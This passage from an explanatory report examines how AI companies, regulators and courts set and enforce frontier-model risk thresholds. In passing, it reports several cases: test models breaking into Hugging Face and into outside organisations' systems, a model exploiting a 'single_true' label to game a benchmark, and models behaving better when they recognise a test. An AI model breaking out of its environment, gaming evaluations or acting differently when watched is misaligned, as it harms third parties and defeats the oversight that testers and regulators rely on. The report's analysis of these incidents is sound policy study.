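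OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because the rule required it to specify the safeguards but not to publish them. It says it restarted the large run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. But smaller-scale training had continued under stricter controls before then, so development of Astra never fully halted after 7 August. OpenAI also announced the Critical finding on the same day that it announced the safeguards were adequate, so there was no period when the duty to halt would clearly have applied. It had expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, but it did not.

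### Provisional scores for biology

The same system card shows how unsettled a numerical threshold can be. To assess whether Astra was also Critical in biology, OpenAI asked it to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. For each test, the company chose a score that would suggest Critical abilities.

| What the model had to predict | Score suggesting Critical | Astra's best score |
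|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI described these scores as preliminary. It set the last three partly by surveying 14 outside experts, said that choosing them was difficult, and expected to change them. It also retired two older tests. In one, the model had to find the only protein out of five that would bind to a target, and was not supposed to know that there was only one. Some versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

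Astra fell short of all four threshold scores, most of them by a wide margin, so their exact values made no difference this time. They will matter for a model that comes close. If one scores 0.61 on the virus test, where the threshold is 0.600, OpenAI could declare it Critical or decide that the threshold had been too low. The framework would permit either because it allows for "holistic judgment."

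### Where the thresholds had force

A threshold matters if it leads a company to do something it would otherwise have avoided or put off. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which is plausible because classifiers cost money and sometimes block legitimate customers. The threshold's effect is clearer at OpenAI, which extended its monitoring of Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. The model reached customers 27 days after OpenAI announced that finding.

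The promises to stop were much weaker. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any model had clearly tested it, and OpenAI interpreted its own narrowly enough to keep working. Both companies had written down which abilities would trigger the strictest measures but had put off deciding what those measures would be. When the models arrived, the people judging which safeguards were good enough worked for companies that wanted to release the models. If OpenAI had set the Critical standard in 2025, it would still have had to judge whether Astra met it, but it could not have chosen the standard after seeing Astra's test results.

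The published rules still had some effect because outsiders could read them. Williams and Freund could compare Anthropic's two policies line by line, and anyone can check OpenAI's conduct against the word "halt". That makes it more embarrassing for a company to abandon a promise, though Anthropic still withdrew its promise to pause in 2026.

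## What can governments and courts require before an AI model is released?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves that their safeguards were good enough, and no law required anyone else to agree. Governments have since limited that freedom. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require a company to set thresholds and follow them. The European Union also lets officials challenge a company's thresholds and take a model off the market. None of these laws requires a company to get approval before a release, although some bills in the US Congress come closer to requiring it. Courts can also hold a company liable after its model has done harm.

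### Europe's code for acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

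A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, each company defines its own acceptance criteria for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must explain why they are appropriate. The criteria must include measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and a safety margin in case the tests miss something. The company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by these criteria. It also sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the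 European Commission that enforces the rules.

Suppose a company decides a model is acceptable unless it doubles a novice's chance of making a known weapon. The AI Office can object that the company gave no reason for choosing a doubling over a rise of 10%. A drug regulator can also object to a sponsor's endpoint, but the drug stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied. An AI company can release its model before it has resolved the AI Office's objection.

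Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

### The dispute over research

The Commission's first big case concerns the testing of AI models rather than their release. It covers OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a test that summer in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, it asked whether the companies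 run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

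The Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before putting a model on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The wording partly supports each side. The exemption plainly covers tests before release, but the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks that arise from a model's development. EU courts also consider a law's purpose and context, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out in discussing a different provision. That helps the Commission, because a duty to assess the dangers of development means little if it begins only when development is over. However, the exemption is meant to protect research. It may also matter whether a model was already on sale, because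 the exemption is a weaker defence for tests of a released model.

If the companies are right, the Commission can withdraw a finished model from the European market but has little power over what the model does in the laboratory. This would be a serious gap, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did their damage in tests.

### Three state laws and a lax company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability.

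If a company announced that it would release any model with less than a 10% chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, SB 53 would not make that threshold unlawful. But the company would have to disclose the threshold, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days if it loosened it further. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.002% of annual sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year.

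New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. A company could have broken that ban even if it fully followed its own framework. But "unreasonable risk" is a standard, so companies would have learned where the limit was only when a court applied it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought most of the act into line with California's law.

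The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A lax company would therefore have to report incidents sooner than in California, but it could leave its thresholds unchanged.

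Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but would need an outside standard to find fault with the rules themselves. A company that promised little could easily show that it had complied.

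State lawmakers could still go further. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. The main bills in Congress would remove much of that opportunity.

### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. A broader draft they released in June also covered topics such as AI literacy and workforce development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

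Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds, but a new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for their frameworks. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

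Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is close to the break-even formula. If a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the verifier could accept up to a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the benefits were $20 billion, the limit would rise to 20%.

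No existing AI law in Europe or the United States comes this close to setting a limit on risk, but the limit would allow a more profitable model to be more dangerous. Nor does the definition require that the people who bear the risk share in the benefits. Under the American safety goals for nuclear plants, by contrast, a neighbour's permitted risk doesn't rise with the value of the electricity. The verifier would also have to estimate the model's benefits, which depend on what customers do with it, and this may be as hard as estimating the risk.

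A verifier that thought the risk was too high would recommend changes, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier could not stop the release, but if it thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after looking at the facts again.

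The verifier and the Secretary would therefore apply different thresholds. In the first example, a 6% chance of catastrophe over the next five years would fail the verifier's test, but the Secretary could not suspend the model unless the danger was "present or impending". The bill doesn't give a probability for that phrase. Later regulations would set out when a company must make the changes its verifier recommends, so they would largely determine whether the verifier's judgement had any effect.

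An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful AI models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A requirement to take a test is weaker than the one in American drug law, which also requires a company to pass.

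### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and should have more authority than existing law or the bills then in Congress would give it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of models that failed high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

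On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophe in almost the same way but give the decision to different people.

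| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| While the case is undecided | The Secretary's order applies at once | The model stays available unless the court orders otherwise |
| Role of judges | They can overturn a final order that is unlawful or arbitrary | They decide every question afresh |
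| Changing the standards | The Commerce Department can issue new rules | Congress has to pass a new law |

Under the draft, a judge would in effect decide how much risk is acceptable for each model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

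Anthropic had some reason to prefer a judge, since a court had found that the Pentagon retaliated against it. A Commerce Secretary able to suspend a model immediately could use that power against a company that had annoyed the president. But the FRONTIER Act already guards against this by letting the company demand a hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof, making first orders expire quickly, and barring any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds.

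Waiting for a court to rule can also be dangerous. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model will enable an attack causing $100 billion in damage in the next month, while suspending it for that month would cost $1 billion. The expected loss from leaving it available is $5 billion, so they should suspend it now. If a judge took a month to hear the evidence, most of the danger would have passed before the ruling, and the judge might not consider a 5% chance "imminent" anyway.

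Both bills would override the three state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and Anthropic would revise it. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escapes and automated AI research. But with state laws overridden and no federal agency able to update the rules, only Congress could have corrected a threshold that turned out to be too weak.

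### Five principles and a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as writing that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That position is hard to reconcile with the draft his company circulated six weeks earlier.

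The speed limit is the most specific of the five. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

With a rule like this, Congress would set the cutoff itself, and an inspector could check compliance with a calendar. Suppose a company needs four months to build each generation with the help of the last, so it produces three a year. A 90-day wait could reduce that to as few as 1.7 or so a year, and a 14-day wait to about 2.7. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. A harmless model would have to wait as long as a dangerous one, and after 90 days the company could use the dangerous one to build its successor unless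 another rule prevented it.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in December. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The Hand formula

A company that complies with all of these laws can still lose a negligence lawsuit and have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The court decides after the harm occurs what care the company should reasonably have taken beforehand.

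The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, hit a tanker and sunk. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if its cost, C, was less than the probability of the harm, p, times its size, L:

C < p × L

Suppose an AI company could isolate its test computers for $2 million. Without isolation, there is a 1% chance that an agent escapes and does $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $5 million. The company would have a duty to isolate the computers if doing so would remove the danger. If isolation would only cut the chance from 1% to 0.8%, it would save an expected $1 million, less than it costs, and the company would not have to do it. British nuclear regulators, who may multiply the benefit by up to 10, could still require it.

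Delaying a release is also a precaution. If a delay costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it reduces the expected loss by $250 million, which is more than the delay costs, so the company should wait. The formula can therefore separate acceptable releases from unacceptable ones without a regulator, whether the company's own framework is lax or careful. A plaintiff could use a competitor's published safeguards to show which precautions were affordable.

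Judges and juries rarely compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm explicitly, and they have to guess the same probabilities that regulators cannot estimate reliably. Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent harms larger than they can pay for. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company expects to pay only $10 million. If a $50 million precaution would remove the risk, the company has a legal duty to take it but saves money by leaving it out.

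That is a good argument for having regulation as well as liability, and Amodei and Mowshowitz both support having the two together. Amodei added that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers, but not developers, from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents involved because it had underestimated them.

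Under the Hand formula, whether OpenAI had a duty to monitor the test depends on how foreseeable a break-in was. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of a test, as OpenAI later estimated for Astra, monitoring a $1 million test would cost $200,000. Suppose a break-in would do $50 million of damage. If a reasonable company would have put the chance of one at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss was $5,000, less than the cost of monitoring, and OpenAI had no duty to pay for it. At 1 in 100, the expected loss was $500,000, and OpenAI should have paid.

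The court would consider what a careful company would have known, so OpenAI's own low estimate would not be decisive. The state could point to earlier tests in which models got around restrictions, and OpenAI could reply that no agents had done anything on this scale before. Hindsight will make the attack look more predictable than it was, a common problem in negligence cases.

Negligence law has no general exemption for research. If California wins on this ground, a developer could be liable for what its models do in a test even if the European Commission finds that the AI Act doesn't apply to them until they go on sale.

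## Who has to prove what, and who checks it?

Deployment decisions differ in who bears the burden of proof and in how much the people checking the evidence depend on the party they are checking. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California has to show that OpenAI was careless, so OpenAI wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. A drug company seeking approval bears the burden itself, so the FDA should refuse the drug if its trials are inconclusive.

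| Field | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (US) | The company that wants a licence | NRC staff, using the company's risk calculations |
| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer before approval; passengers afterwards, because the FAA needs grounds to withdraw it | The FAA, and manufacturers' employees acting for it |
| Medicines (US) | The company | FDA staff, using trials the company ran |
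| Weapons | Article 36 doesn't say | The state's own reviewers, usually in secret |
| Driverless cars (California) | The company before it gets a permit; the public afterwards | The DMV, largely using the company's data |
| Frontier AI | Mostly up to each company | The company's staff, and outsiders it lets in |

Every checker in the table relies on the developer for much of its data, and the NRC and the FDA also charge fees to the companies they regulate. A drug company that dislikes a finding can't stop paying the FDA or choose another regulator, but an AI company can usually end an outside evaluator's access.

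### Approving or refusing the same pump

Suppose a regulator will accept at most 10 serious malfunctions per million days of use from a new insulin pump. In a trial covering 500,000 days of use, the pump has four serious malfunctions, a rate of 8 per million. With so few malfunctions, the true rate could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of rates that fit the data, runs from 2.2 to 20.5 per million.

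The whole interval must lie below 10 to prove that the pump is safe, and above 10 to prove that it is dangerous. The interval includes 10, so neither can be proved. With the same limit, data and 95% standard, the pump therefore stays off the market if the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe, but reaches patients if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous.

Moving the limit would have much less effect. A manufacturer who had to prove that the pump met it would still fail if the regulator raised the limit from 10 to 20. If the regulator instead had to prove that the pump exceeded the limit, it couldn't keep the pump off the market even by cutting the limit to 3. For any limit between 2.2 and 20.5, the outcome depends only on who has the burden of proof.

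More evidence narrows that range. With 40 malfunctions in 5 million days, the interval would run from 5.7 to 10.9 per million days, and the two rules would still give different answers. With 400 in 50 million days, it would run from 7.2 to 8.8, and the pump would pass under both. The burden of proof therefore matters most for new products, which have short records.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. In December the FAA's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over roughly 45 years. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

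An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union did so on 12 March, before investigators had established the cause. The FAA said on 12 March that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

The regulators had much the same public evidence, with two similar-looking crashes of the new Boeing 737 MAX within five months. China and the EU wanted proof that the aircraft was safe before it flew again, while the FAA wanted proof that it was dangerous before grounding it. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes. Boeing then had to show that its redesign was safe, which took until November 2020.

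The FAA had certified MCAS with extensive help from Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. One practical reason for this is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, also told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But an international review found only about 45 FAA staff overseeing some 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

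Important information did not reach everyone at the FAA who needed it. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, so that it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

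Boeing also assumed pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. A House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and none of them told the agency.

Boeing rated the severity of an MCAS failure itself, and so in effect chose how much it had to prove. The four-second assumption helped it rate the failure as less than catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have required Boeing to show that no single fault could bring the aircraft down, and MCAS would have failed that test because it relied on one sensor at a time.

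In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must check manufacturers' assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on critical systems. It also approves each authorised employee individually, and supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face fines.

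These reforms deal with most of what went wrong, but the company still pays the employees who check it. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had made retaliation against them harder but still possible.

### Why AI tests are hard to read

Testers can prove that an AI model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. If the model fails, they have shown only that they couldn't get it to succeed, so OpenAI treats its results as a minimum for what the model can do. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that companies should also set their thresholds lower to allow for what internet users will eventually get out of a model. If a model completes a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts, testers who try 100 times have a 90% chance of seeing no successes, but a million attempts by the public would produce about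 1,000 successes.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI model can learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it. More tests of the same kind won't help, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

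Tests also go out of date, as Anthropic found with its long laboratory trial. In each case the error tends to make the latest models look safer than they are. A company that treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise therefore benefits from weak tests.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy.

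The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous material. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
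| Succeeded at growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

There was no sign that AI helped with the core tasks, which the researchers had named in advance as the main outcome. But people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even made success less likely. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

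The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

For the main outcome, the confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose a company's rule is that a model must not double a novice's chance of success. The interval includes values above and below 2, so the trial doesn't show whether the models met this limit. A company that had to show its model was safe would have to hold it back, while one that only had to hold back models shown to be dangerous could release it.

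The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project. It provides little evidence about experts, or about beginners with more practice at using AI. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

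The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Evidence about automated research is even harder for outsiders to get, because the companies hold most of it. The nonprofit evaluator METR has repeatedly checked Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Among other problems, the report cited a survey on the use of Anthropic's models whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

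In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the company's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet 2" is accurate for 1.97, but "about 2" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

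METR also carried out its own assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

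METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

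An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's threshold of 2, so these scores can't establish whether the company had crossed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had. Anthropic declared the threshold met a few days later, but it based this on a forecast.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on them.

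Anthropic's reason is credible, since a rival would want to know how the company had doubled its pace. But the company could give the same reason for removing embarrassing evidence, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let Congress read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

### Evaluators inside the company

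In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

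The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, long before an outside tester would normally have seen them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors its models properly or takes warnings seriously. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the break-in supports its case.

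Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff, had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and was too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

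METR's published findings from November were less favourable to the August report than Anthropic's own view, which counts against the charge that METR is too close to the company to criticise it. METR is more independent than the Boeing employees who act for the FAA, but it still has less power. Those employees can refuse to sign a certification finding, while METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

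OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. METR, for example, will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem completely, though an employee's warning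 could still stay out of the report. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had cautioned that evaluators might achieve little if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

### Safety cases

Safety cases, which Waymo and Google DeepMind already write, put the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that each safety case applies to a given context. For an AI model, the developer might argue that the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that the computers it runs on would contain the damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, and critics can challenge any claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments could also use safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future rules.

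OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026, when it kept its largest training run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its guidelines of 28 September would make this routine for large runs that use reinforcement learning. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Before a run starts or continues, the team responsible documents how it has trained the model to behave, contained it and monitored it. A colleague outside the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The reviewers include a senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority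 alert in time.

The vetoes improve on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the advisory group can't block a release. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines give auditors enough access to verify the argument, but not a veto.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities emerge as models grow. Context also makes this harder, since a reactor has one site and one purpose, whereas people use a general-purpose model for things its developer never considered. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a safety case may leave out a use that causes harm.

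A safety case can fail if its writers assume from the start that the aircraft is safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ, the company that the Ministry of Defence had appointed as independent adviser, supported the safety case without checking it properly.

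## When is it legitimate to move the line?

A threshold can turn out to be in the wrong place, so the people in charge of it need a way to move it. Suppose the insulin-pump regulator, whose limit is 10 serious malfunctions per million days of use, is assessing a new pump that has 12. The regulator might discover that its staff had counted malfunctions caused by patients dropping the pump. Leaving those out would correct a poor measure without changing the risk the regulator accepts.

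A regulator might raise its risk limit for insulin pumps to 15 because it decides that diabetics without a pump face worse dangers. This allows more risk, so the people who will bear it have a claim to be heard. Or it might raise the limit to 15 so that it can approve a pump that scored 12, because the manufacturer has already built the factory.

The new limit is 15 whether it was moved to save a product that was about to fail or to reflect a considered decision to accept more risk, so nobody can tell which happened from the number alone. A limit moved to save a product may even be sensible. But if the limit moves whenever a product is about to fail, it can't stop any product.

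### Why a rescue looks like a correction

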